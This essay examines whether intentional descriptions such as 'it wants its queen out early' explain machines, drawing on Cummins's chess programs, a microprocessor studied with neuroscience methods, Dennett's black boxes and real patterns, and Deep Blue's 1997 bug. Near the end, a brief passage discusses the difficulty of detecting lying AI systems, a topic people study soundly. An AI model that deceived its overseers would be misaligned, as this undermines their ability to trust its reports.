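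Chandler prefers to describe the program as *wanting* its queen out early. On this account, a system tacitly desires whatever outcome its behaviour has the function of producing, even if nothing inside it represents that outcome. Chandler says this applies to the Order program because it was designed to bring the queen out. But according to Cummins, the designer put the pieces in that order to keep the queen at home, and its early appearance is a side effect. So by Chandler's own definition, the Rule program has the desire, because its programmer wrote the instruction to bring the queen out early, but the Order program does not.

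### Changing the conditions

In ordinary games against competent opponents, all four programs bring the queen out early, and the designer's remark fits them equally well. Cummins's descriptions are detailed enough to work out how the programs would behave in other situations, though he did not ask this himself. The weak opponent in the table below does not try to disrupt the program's plans and often leaves pieces where pawns and knights can attack them. The learning program adjusts its stored goals and numerical weights after each loss but cannot rewrite its own instructions.

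| Program | Against a weak opponent | With less weight on aggression | After learning from losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Queen comes out | Queen comes out | Queen stays home once the program drops the goal |
| Order | Queen often stays home | Queen stays home | Queen stays home once the weight has fallen far enough |
| Centre | Queen stays home | Queen comes out | Queen stays home if the program gives up its tactics for the centre |
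| Rule | Queen comes out | Queen comes out | Queen still comes out |

The weak opponent makes the biggest difference to the Centre program. The Centre program's tactics succeed and its knights are safe, so its queen has no reason to move. The Order program brings its queen out less often because an opponent who leaves pieces under attack gives the pawns and knights aggressive moves to make, and one of these will pass before the program gets to the queen. If the weak opponent instead only shuffled pieces behind a solid wall of pawns, the Order program's queen would come out as usual. The opponent hardly affects the other two programs. The Goal program needs only the circumstance that triggers its goal, which Cummins takes to arise from the program's own way of opening the game.

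Lowering the weight on aggression affects only the Order program, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the program scores each move as

score = (1 − w) × soundness + w × aggression

where w is the weight on aggression, and accepts the first move that scores at least 6. A quiet knight move has soundness 8 and aggression 2. An early queen move has soundness 3 and aggression 9.

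- With w = 0.6, the knight move scores 4.4 and fails. The queen move scores 6.6, so the program plays it.
- With w = 0.2, the knight move scores 6.8. The program plays it and never gets as far as the queen, whose move would have scored 4.2.

The knight move passes only when w is at most one-third, and the queen move only when w is at least one-half. In between, neither passes and the program needs some other way to choose. Someone who knows this mechanism can predict the setting at which the habit will disappear. The remark that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early" gives no hint that aggression is involved.

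What a program learns from its losses depends on what it can change. The Goal program has a record of pursuing DEPLOY THE QUEEN in the games it lost, so it can connect the goal with the losses and drop it. If it does so by lowering the queen's rating, the original instruction will select the next-highest-rated piece, and the program may start bringing its rooks out too early. The Order program can correct the fault by reducing the weight on aggression, without registering anything about queens. The Centre program can improve only by playing opponents good enough to punish it. The Rule program may learn better squares for its queen to retreat to, but it will keep bringing the queen out because learning cannot change the instruction. Cummins remarks that builders of expert systems rarely distinguish stored rules from executed instructions, and that the distinction matters only if they want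 a system to alter its own rules.

The Goal program and the Rule program differ only in the last column, but the programmer can tell them apart more quickly by lowering the queen's rating. The Goal program will then bring out a different piece, while the Rule program will play as before. The Order program tries low-rated pieces first, so the same change would make it reach its queen sooner.

An observer who had seen only ordinary games could not have predicted these differences. If the observer thought the four mechanisms equally likely, they should have considered the program only somewhat more likely than not to bring its queen out early against a weak opponent, although it had been almost certain to do so in every game so far.

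### Only a heuristic?

Dennett would not be surprised that different mechanisms can fit one intentional description. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely match Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different kind of computation. Dennett holds that Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well. But he stipulates that their programs give the same output for every input, whereas the four chess programs agree only within a certain range of games. Real systems are usually more like the chess programs, because people observe them in a limited range of conditions and then want to predict what they will do outside it.

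Within the range, opponents could use the designer's remark, and it could have turned out false, since another program might have kept its queen at home. This makes it much better than the explanation of why the lectern stays where it is. Dennett was also right that the remark can be useful without a matching symbol in the machine, and he later argued that patterns of this kind are real even when nothing inside corresponds to them piece by piece.

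The remark is a poor guide for anyone who wants to change the program, and here Fodor has a point. In the Order, Centre and Rule programs, no thought about getting the queen out early takes part in choosing the move, so a repairer who tried to find and remove that thought would find nothing. The Goal program does have such a thought, and deleting it would stop the program from bringing its queen out early. Fodor's requirement picks out the one program in which the remark names a cause. However, it groups the other three together as cases without explicit representation, although they need different repairs and each has a different row in the table.

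Cummins gives the most useful account of the four, because he asks what kind of information is present and where. He objects to Dennett's readiness to ascribe beliefs without asking how they relate to what the system represents. The table supports him, since the answer to that question determines what the program will do next. But his method requires knowing how the program works. Neural networks have no list of instructions to read, so researchers have had to find representations by experiment, as they did with the chess network Leela.

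For three of the programs, it would be wrong to call the remark only a heuristic, because it describes something in the machine: a goal in one, a badly tuned scoring method in another and an instruction in the third. A listener can't tell from the remark which it is. In the Centre program, the remark describes the combined effect of the machine and its usual opponents, and a player who sat back and waited for the queen to come out would not see it happen.

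Dennett can answer that the remark was a rough first attempt, and that a better intentional description would work better in new conditions. This is true of some of the programs. "It thinks quiet moves are too timid" suits the Order program, and correctly predicts that the queen will stay at home when a knight has something to attack or when the programmer makes the program less aggressive. "It wants the centre, and will use its queen to save its knights" works similarly for the Centre program. But people would arrive at these descriptions by reading the code or watching the programs in unusual games, not by looking harder at the games they had already seen. A better description is hard to find for the Rule program, which will keep bringing its queen out early even after losing a hundred games that way, whereas a player who believed the queen should come out early would begin to doubt it.

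## A fully mapped microprocessor and Dennett's two black boxes

Cummins could tell his four chess programs apart because he knew how each one worked. Someone who opens up an unfamiliar machine doesn't know this, but might hope to work it out by recording everything that happens inside. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers already understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their results against the right answer.

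### Three games on one chip

An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and identified 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. A transistor in such a chip is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. The resulting simulator reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours, as if the chip were an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so each game started up and ran for ten seconds without a player.

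Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do after losing it. The researchers did the same with the chip, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

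(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding bits, that are not specific to any game. Suppose a fault makes the chip add wrongly only when a sum is greater than 127. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that produces such a sum before its first frame, only that game will fail. But a programmer could make Pitfall fail too by changing one number in its code.

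The 1,565 harmless lesions are just as easy to misread. A transistor may matter only later in a game or in an untested game, or other parts of the chip may be able to do its work. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied this last possibility in a small network that played an arcade game. They disabled every node and link, singly and in groups, because many functions depend on several parts acting together. If either of two parts is enough to keep a signal going, disabling one changes nothing, and only disabling both reveals what they do.

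Other standard methods gave results that resembled findings about brains. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel just displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, much as some cells in an animal's visual system respond to particular stimuli. But none of the five examples they showed was directly involved in setting the brightness. The switching and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

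They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal based on the second signal's own past. They applied it to the average activity of five regions of the chip, and it correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher who did not already know how the chip works could not have told the true findings from the false ones.

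### What did explain the chip

Computer science students learn an account that does explain the processor. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, and then changes a number in a register or in memory. If the instruction is to add two registers, the signals connect them to the arithmetic unit, which contains an adder made of smaller adders, one for each binary place. Each smaller adder takes two bits and a carry from the place to its right. It outputs a 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and passes on a carry if at least two are.

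This account mostly ignores individual transistors, but it lets an engineer predict how a fault will affect a program that nobody has run. For example, if the carry out of the fourth place is stuck at 1, every sum that should not carry there will be 16 too high, so 3 + 2 will give 21. The lesion experiment could not have supported this prediction, because it recorded only whether a frame appeared.

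The account belongs to the design stance. It contains no beliefs or goals, and adding them would not improve its predictions. Jonas and Kording thought a better theory would have helped them most, because someone who knows that processors have adders can look for one. They also suggested controlling exactly which code the chip was running. If it had done only addition, the lesions would have been much easier to interpret.

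The adders and registers work the same way in all three games, so they cannot explain why one draws a gorilla and another a row of aliens. The explanation is in the games' programs. Similarly, someone who understood every circuit of a chip running a chess program would still have to find out whether the program was trying to keep its rook.

### Replies and later uses

Researchers in other fields also used the example. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) asks whether a tinnitus researcher could understand a microprocessor, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulator among systems for testing methods of finding causes.

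In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) replied that the argument needed a formal definition of understanding. They model a system as a network of nodes, each of which computes a function of its inputs at every time step. An intervention changes the function of one node at one time step. On their definition, someone has reverse-engineered the system if they can write a short program that takes a desired change in its behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce that change. The limit on length rules out a program that stores a simulation of the whole system and tries every set of interventions. By this standard, a perfect simulator of the 6502 does not amount to an understanding of the chip, even though it predicts every voltage.

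They also prove that no method can reverse-engineer every system of this kind. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Like the limit McCarthy found for his robots in the Game of Life, this one applies to general methods and does not prevent anyone from understanding a particular chip. Gurushankar and Grover work out solutions for some simple networks.

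Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the chip to train a better method of causal discovery. They disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In the first stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed such an effect. They then trained a neural network on the undisturbed activity of pairs from one half of the chip, labelled as causal or not, and tested it on the other half. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing would score about the share of pairs that are causal. Their network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, while four standard methods, including Granger causality, averaged between 0.08 and 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games, which were not in its training data.

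This is real progress in finding out which transistor affects which, though it required thousands of right answers from the same chip. Such a list is hard to use because what a transistor affects depends on what the rest of the chip is doing. In the experiment, disturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one moment but very few at two earlier ones. Even with a list of causal pairs for each moment, someone would still have to discover that some of the transistors form an adder.

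### Two boxes and a wire

An engineer can explain how the 6502 adds two numbers without asking what the numbers stand for. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) describes an imaginary machine that cannot be explained this way. He invented the fable in reply to a 1990 talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, and later used it to answer critics who thought his view made beliefs and meanings by-products with no effects of their own.

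A copper wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, scientists find that button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green light flash. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits down the wire. Box B contains an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. The scientists can trace any string through the few billion operations that lead to a light, and they find nothing odd at any step. But if they change one bit of a string from box A, the amber light almost always comes on, as it does for almost every random string.

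The scientists still cannot tell the colour of a new string without running it through the box. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, so billions of trials leave practically all of them untested. Opening box A does not help. It contains another computer, with a different program, which uses a fast internal clock to decide how to build each string. About once in a billion presses, a button produces the wrong colour.

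Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, then explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with facts about the world and had written software to derive further facts from them. Button *a* makes box A choose a statement that is true according to its database and send it in English, with the letters encoded as bits. Button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence into its own language, checks it against its own database, and flashes red for true or green for false. It flashes amber if the string is not a well-formed English sentence.

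Now anyone can make a red string by encoding "Cows are larger than mice", or a green one by encoding "Seven is less than three". Two databases written by different people will sometimes disagree, which also explains the rare wrong colours.

### Objections to Al and Bo

Some philosophers in the fable object that red strings are not exactly the true ones, because some truths are too long to send and the databases contain mistakes. They propose that a string is red if it is a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes". This description is also better for prediction. Suppose a country moves its capital after Bo has finished his database. A sentence naming the new capital is true, but box B will flash green. To predict this, people have to go by the box's information, even where it is wrong, as they do with a chess computer. A few critics still find the definition inexact, and Al and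 Bo answer that nobody has a better one.

Another objection is that the regularity can be used to predict the lights but is not causal. In the fable, others reply that pressing button *a* causes the red light to flash just as turning the ignition key causes a car to start, and that the scientists can trace the whole path in every case. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) had already given an example that isolates the effect of meaning. An English sign offering a free lunch will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. People can do a similar experiment on box B by editing what the database contains about a country's capital. The light should then change colour for sentences about that capital but not for sentences about whales.

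The critics then say that redness must be a very complicated *syntactic* property, concerning only the shapes and order of the symbols. They do not say which property it is, or how a child can produce examples of it so easily. Dennett accepts that such a property exists but calls it "utterly inscrutable".

He overstates this, because one can describe the property without mentioning truth or belief: a string is red if it decodes into a sentence that box B's software can derive from its database. But to predict colours this way, people need a copy of the database and have to carry out the derivations, which is nearly the same as running the machine. If they know the sentences are about the world, they can use their own knowledge of cows and mice instead. It is also hard to see how the scientists would have thought of the syntactic description before anyone recognised the strings as English.

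The last objection is that the boxes have only "as if" meaning. Al and Bo reply that if they had been sitting inside the boxes, sending and judging the sentences themselves, surely everyone would have agreed that the red light meant that Bo believed the sentence. But Bo's brain also works by responding to the physical form of signals, so anyone who denies that the box has real beliefs must name a relevant difference between the box and the brain. Some of the philosophers answer that Al and Bo were in the boxes in a sense, because they had modelled the databases on their own beliefs. This may be right about where the meaning came from, but it does not change which light will flash. Others conclude that nothing has meaning, not even what people say.

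The boxes are an easy case in one respect, because their databases store the basic facts as sentences and so largely meet Fodor's demand for explicit representation. *Real Patterns* addresses the harder question of whether beliefs can be real when they don't correspond one-to-one to anything inside the system.

### A description shorter than the record

Dennett starts with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, which gives five black bars. He calls this pattern *bar code* and prints six versions with different amounts of random noise. In one version the bars are almost perfect, and in another nobody can see them.

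One way to send such a picture is to state the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this full record the bit map. For the almost perfect version, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts data as random if no description of them is shorter than the data themselves. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

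An illustrative calculation shows how noise affects this. If each dot has a probability ε of being the wrong colour, the most efficient code needs on average about

900 × [−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)] bits

to specify the errors. Suppose that describing the bars takes another 50 bits.

| Share of wrong dots | Bits for the errors | Total, including the bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 73 | 123 |
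| 10% | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

At 50 per cent noise, describing the bars only adds to the 900 bits of the bit map, so there is no longer a real pattern. At 25 per cent there is still a real pattern, but describing the dots in fewer than 900 bits takes a clever code. A plain list of the 225 wrong dots needs about 10 bits to number each one, or about 2,250 bits in all, far more than the bit map.

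Someone could try to cheat by naming one of the pictures "F" and sending just that letter. Dennett replies that a name works only as part of a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names in such a system have to be 900 bits long.

### A chess player made of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett applies this test to a chess player in Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells in which McCarthy imagined his robots. The physical stance works perfectly here, because one rule determines every cell's next state, nothing is hidden, and there is no noise. Yet people who watch the grid soon talk about larger objects, such as the *glider*, a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears one cell away diagonally, or the *eater*, which can destroy a glider in four steps. They can often predict what these objects will do without working out each cell, though stray debris may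 make their predictions wrong.

A general-purpose computer built out of gliders, eaters and other parts could run a program that plays chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-copying pattern containing such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the pattern would need a screen about three kilometres across, and someone who did not know what it was would see a faint glow.

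Dennett points out that an observer who does know can predict what will happen next in several ways. The observer can calculate the cells, following a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand steps, which would take about thirty years at a billion cells a second. The observer can also treat the pattern as a computer and work through its program, or ask what White's best move is and predict the stream of gliders that stands for that move.

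This last prediction is quick but much less precise. Dennett says in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. With 32 legal moves, that would leave about three. The prediction may also fail if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine.

The chess description is also not a compressed version of the full record, since nobody could work out the state of 10¹³ cells from knowing that White will take a rook. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues, from the practice of data scientists, that this use of compression does not justify Dennett's conclusion. Dennett does allow for inexact copies that keep only "the" pattern that matters to someone. But then the pattern's reality no longer depends only on the length of the description, because someone has to choose what to keep.

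Another difficulty is that the observer has to know which groups of cells stand for which chess moves. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, a summary of work by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, reports his view that compressibility is not enough because it leaves out the interpretation. With a contrived enough key, one could read a game of chess into the bubbles in a glass of beer, but the key would contain the whole game and would have to be rewritten for every move. A key for the Life machine can be short and still work for moves nobody has seen. One can therefore meet the objection by counting the key's length as part of the description and using the same key throughout.

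What the reader already knows also affects the count. Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, base their test on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given certain other data as input. Al and Bo's explanation is very short for someone who already has English and general knowledge, but would be enormously long for someone who had to be taught both.

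### Are the patterns in people real?

Dennett compares five views on whether beliefs are real. According to Fodor, beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, with less noise, in the structures of the brain. The bar-code pictures had a cleaner pattern behind them, because a program made perfect bars and then added errors. But Dennett also made similar pictures without drawing any bars. He scattered black dots around five centres, with fewer dots farther from each centre. Then he repeatedly placed a narrow window at random and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority, which produced fairly sharp edges. Someone predicting the next dot can use "five bars" for both kinds of picture.

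The difference matters to someone who wants to change the picture, because changing one number in the first process's program moves a bar, while the second process has no such number. So Fodor's question about what produces the pattern is a good one, even if Dennett is right that a pattern can be real without being produced in Fodor's way.

A similar dispute has begun over language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) holds that linguistic structure can be a real pattern in a neural network even if no fixed circuit corresponds to it. One commentator, Millière, expects that studying the networks' internals will do more to reveal exactly how they solve linguistic tasks. The reply is that there probably won't be such clear answers about which algorithms are the real ones.

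The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which people would give up talk of beliefs. Dennett agrees that descriptions of the brain must in the end predict more of what people do, but thinks they may be too cumbersome to use. At the other extreme, Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies that astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. If people can keep winning bets on a pattern, it must depend on something in the world. This is a good answer to the view that intentional talk is only a heuristic, but it is weaker evidence about *what* in the machine such talk describes, as the early queen showed.

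### Two observers, two patterns

The fifth philosopher, Donald Davidson, agreed with Dennett that beliefs are as real as the patterns in behaviour. He also accepted that two observers could describe the same person's beliefs differently and both be right, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dennett thinks the two descriptions can differ more than that, because they can lead to different predictions about what the person will do.

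Dennett's observers, Brown and Jones, each have their own account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts are broadly alike but lead to different predictions. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself, while Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Over a lifetime, both may predict far better than chance. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, in which case the choice between them is up to the observer.

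Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brown and Jones each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 800 and are right about 760 of these. On the other 200 each is right half the time, so both score 86 per cent. A third observer who could tell who was right each time they disagreed would score 96 per cent. Dennett's conclusion requires that nobody can tell this by looking at Ella's beliefs and desires. He admits that someone who examined her brain closely enough might have predicted the fatal act, but says this person would no longer be using the intentional stance.

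Critics of Dennett can go further and argue that any data divides into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so if one pattern is real, all of them are. But most of these divisions give descriptions longer than the bit map and predict new data no better than chance. Dennett also allows that people can refute an account of someone's beliefs, for example when its defender has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. His test therefore excludes many patterns, but it does not rank those that pass. If Jones sees bars with a lot of noise and Brown finds some order in that noise, both win their bets, and Jones may earn more because his method is quicker.

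The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* suggests a way to rank them, using a technique for constructing the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as any pattern in that signal can. When the review was written, no one had proved that only one such model exists. Even if only one exists, it need not mention beliefs, and it might be too large for Brown or Jones to use.

The same problem arises for people who want to catch AI systems lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many similar accounts of a system's beliefs may predict the same behaviour in the situations that matter, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. But researchers can do things to a machine that nobody could do to Ella, such as running it again from the same state, changing one thing inside it, and putting it in situations where the rival accounts predict different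 behaviour. For example, a programmer could lower the weight on aggression in the program that brings its queen out early.

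## Deep Blue in 1997: a programming error taken for deep thought

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He could not rerun the machine or change anything inside it, and could judge it only by its moves. He had beaten an earlier version the year before. This time he won the first game but lost the match 3½ to 2½. Fifteen years later a story spread that he had lost because he took a programming error for deep thought. The error did happen, but it is much less certain that it affected his play.

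### Deep Blue's last move in the first game

Deep Blue was already losing the first game when it played a rook to d1 on move 44. Kasparov pushed a pawn to one step from becoming a queen, and IBM's team resigned. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained the rook move to the radio reporter Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Campbell said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but a bug made it switch to a random move at the last second.

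Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, gives more detail in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). A participant in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, quoted the passages. Without the bug, Deep Blue would have played its rook to f5. The bug involved how the program managed its thinking time. It had also made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match. The programmer Joe Hoane worked late after the first game and fixed it.

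According to a press report carried by MacSurfer (2012), however, the program could not pick a move and used a fall-back mechanism that chose one at random. Hyatt doubted that anyone would write such a mechanism. Another participant replied that nobody had to, because a bug can make a program's choice effectively random. Campbell's and Hsu's accounts fit this reply better, since in both the machine had found a reasonable move and then played another.

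### What happened in the second game

Some reports put the error in the wrong game. TIME suggests that a glitch produced the surprising move in game two that made Kasparov suspect cheating. Klint Finley's Wired article quotes a grandmaster's praise for an "incredibly refined move" and then attributes that move to the bug. The move was bishop to e4, the 37th of game two. Hoane had fixed the bug by then, and the move was sound.

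Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had certain traps that computers always fell for, and that he set one in this game. Kasparov expected Deep Blue to move its queen to b6, which seemed to win pawns, because programs were known for grabbing material. Deep Blue instead played the bishop move, which left Kasparov with no counterplay. He could not believe that a machine had found it, and he hinted that a person had helped.

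The machine's log, which Hyatt reproduces, shows an ordinary search. Chess programs usually search to a small depth first, then one half-move deeper, and so on until time runs out. At depths 9 and 10, Deep Blue ranked the queen move first, with scores of 53 and 55. At depth 11 the queen move's score dropped to 32, and the bishop move, at 37, replaced it. Hyatt gave the position to his own program, Crafty, which also chose the queen move at first and changed to the bishop move after less than half a minute.

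Sources also disagree about how long Deep Blue spent on the bishop move. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives roughly 15 minutes, but the timer in the log stops at 199, evidently seconds. Deep Blue probably spent the 15 minutes two moves earlier, where Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place them in *A new era*. Michael Khodarkovsky was on Kasparov's team, and the 15 minutes were among the things that made the team suspicious.

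Eight moves after the bishop move, Kasparov resigned. Players on the internet soon found that he could apparently have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the drawing line ran slightly beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search. Kasparov had not seen it either. According to Greengard, he would have tried it against a person but was sure that the computer would never allow it. Analysts still argue about the position. In another online discussion, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one participant reports that Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* (2017) says the position was lost, while another, Milos, insists that every line ends in a draw.

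### Silver's inference

The statistician Nate Silver connected the two games in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He wrote that Kasparov's team worked out that the rook move to f5 would also have lost, but only after about twenty moves, and concluded that Deep Blue had seen that far ahead. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes Silver's view that Kasparov took the strange play for "a sign of superior intelligence". If so, Kasparov may have missed the draw the next day because he overrated the machine.

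Campbell has a similar theory, but he told Foo he doesn't know whether it is true, and he had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move. Greengard asked Kasparov, who called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. His denial is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them and a champion has reasons to reject this explanation in particular.

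Kasparov's side made statements closer to the time of the match that are better evidence, and they point to game two. In a statement a week after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat reproduce, Kasparov called game two decisive and wrote of the machine's "very human sense of danger" when it declined a short-term gain. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that Deep Blue played game one the way they were used to seeing computers play, and that their suspicions began with the second game. The bishop move was enough to make Kasparov overrate his opponent, so the bug may have contributed to his resignation but isn't needed to explain it.

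In a 2016 podcast, Kasparov said that research for his book had given him more respect for IBM's team and a lower opinion of both Deep Blue's play and his own.

### Why the move looked like a decision

Dennett had warned that design flaws can defeat intentional predictions, and the rook move shows how hard it can be to recognise such a flaw even afterwards. An observer who assumes good play and sees a bad-looking move can always keep the assumption by supposing that the machine found something the observer missed. Because Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, there was hardly any limit to what one could suppose it had found, unlike with a human opponent. Campbell told Scientific American, in *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), that it usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead and in some lines twenty pairs or more, so it was not absurd to think that it had found a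 loss twenty moves away.

The result of the game could not correct this misinterpretation either. Players can usually recognise a bad move by what it loses, but Deep Blue was already losing. One would expect it to resign whether the move was an accident or the machine had calculated that nothing could save it.

Experience with the machine was another reason to take a strange move for deep thought. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, Campbell recalls many moves that upset the team so much that they assumed a bug, but after a long investigation they found that every other move was worse. He says that as the programs improved, a strange move was almost always a good one. Someone relying on this record would usually have been right, but would have misjudged move 44.

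Hyatt made the same kind of mistake when Silver's story came out. He had proofread Hsu's manuscript years earlier but had forgotten the passage about the bug. He called the claim that the move was random nonsense and, according to another participant, suggested that the rook move might have been the best Deep Blue saw. He changed his mind when someone quoted the book. Hyatt knew as much about chess programs as almost anyone, so ignorance of computers can't explain his mistake.

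Commentators also gave reasons for Deep Blue's good moves. A chess column in The Independent explained a quiet rook move in game two by the plans it made possible for White, and concluded that Deep Blue must have worked out those plans for itself. It may have, but its evaluation function recognised thousands of patterns, and a program that gives a bonus to rooks on lines that might open later could make the same move without working out any plan.

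Some bugs can be described from the intentional stance. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) relates that, about three months before the match, the team found that the machine was seeing queens that weren't there when it searched far ahead. An observer can describe this as a false belief and use it to predict moves, since a machine that "thinks" it will have an extra queen should head for positions where the queen appears. The error at move 44, by contrast, came after the calculation, and no belief or goal explains why the machine would calculate that f5 held out longest and then play d1. The move also fails McCarthy's test for a deliberate action, because nothing suggests that it would have been different if the machine's aims had been different.

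### What would have exposed the error

Reading the log was the quickest way to find out why Deep Blue played the move. The machine printed the line of play it currently rated best, and by Campbell's and Hsu's accounts that line would have begun with the rook moving to f5. Deep thought is a hard way to explain why the machine would play a different move from the one its log showed as its choice. Kasparov asked for the logs, but IBM released them only later, as The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* notes.

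A replay would have helped, but one different move in it would prove little, because the computer might not always make the same move in the same position. Hsu told Horgan this in a 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, explaining that many processors searched at once and small differences in timing could change the result.

Made-up figures can illustrate how many replays it might take to tell a real preference from an accident. Suppose nine in ten strange moves are good moves that the machine really prefers, and the rest are accidents. Suppose also that it repeats a preferred move 80 per cent of the time and an accidental one 5 per cent of the time. If it plays the rook to f5 instead of d1 in a replay, that result is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, times as likely if d1 was a real preference as if it was an accident. The odds that d1 was a real preference fall from 9 to 1 to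 about 1.9 to 1, or a 65 per cent chance. A second such replay lowers the chance to 29 per cent, and a third to 8 per cent.

The remaining check was to analyse the positions with another program, as Kasparov's team did with several from game two. This works well for the bishop move, because Crafty's analysis supported it and so secret human help isn't needed to explain it. It works less well for the rook move. Another program could have shown that f5 lasted longer, but someone who believed Deep Blue had searched deeply could reply that the weaker program had not looked far enough. Programs also disagree for ordinary reasons. The organisers used the program Fritz to analyse the games on stage, and Schaeffer and Plaat report that its assessments in game one differed greatly from the experts' and reportedly from Deep Blue's.

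IBM's testers checked the lines that Deep Blue printed while it was searching, as well as the moves it played. Campbell says in the Computer History Museum interview that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin reported odd moves in these lines even if they appeared only for an instant. The team then had to find out whether the search, the evaluation or Benjamin was wrong. The printed lines were worth checking because good play is weak evidence that the code is sound. Campbell had found that a chess program can contain horrendous errors and still play reasonably, because the search makes up for them.

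### Playing against the search horizon

Predicting a machine's behaviour from its defects takes a different skill. Anti-computer play means steering the game towards positions that a program is known to misjudge. It mainly exploited the *search horizon*, the limit on how far ahead a program searches.

Besides overlooking dangers beyond the horizon, a program can lose extra material by delaying a danger it has already detected until it falls beyond the horizon. Suppose the program's bishop is trapped and the opponent will take it next move. The program can make a quiet move and lose the bishop, worth three points. Or it can push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen. The opponent has to respond, so they take the pawn and capture the bishop a move later, and the program loses both.

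| Search depth | Score of the quiet move | Score of the pawn push | Program plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 half-moves | −3 | −1 | Pawn push |
| 4 half-moves | −3 | −4 | Quiet move |

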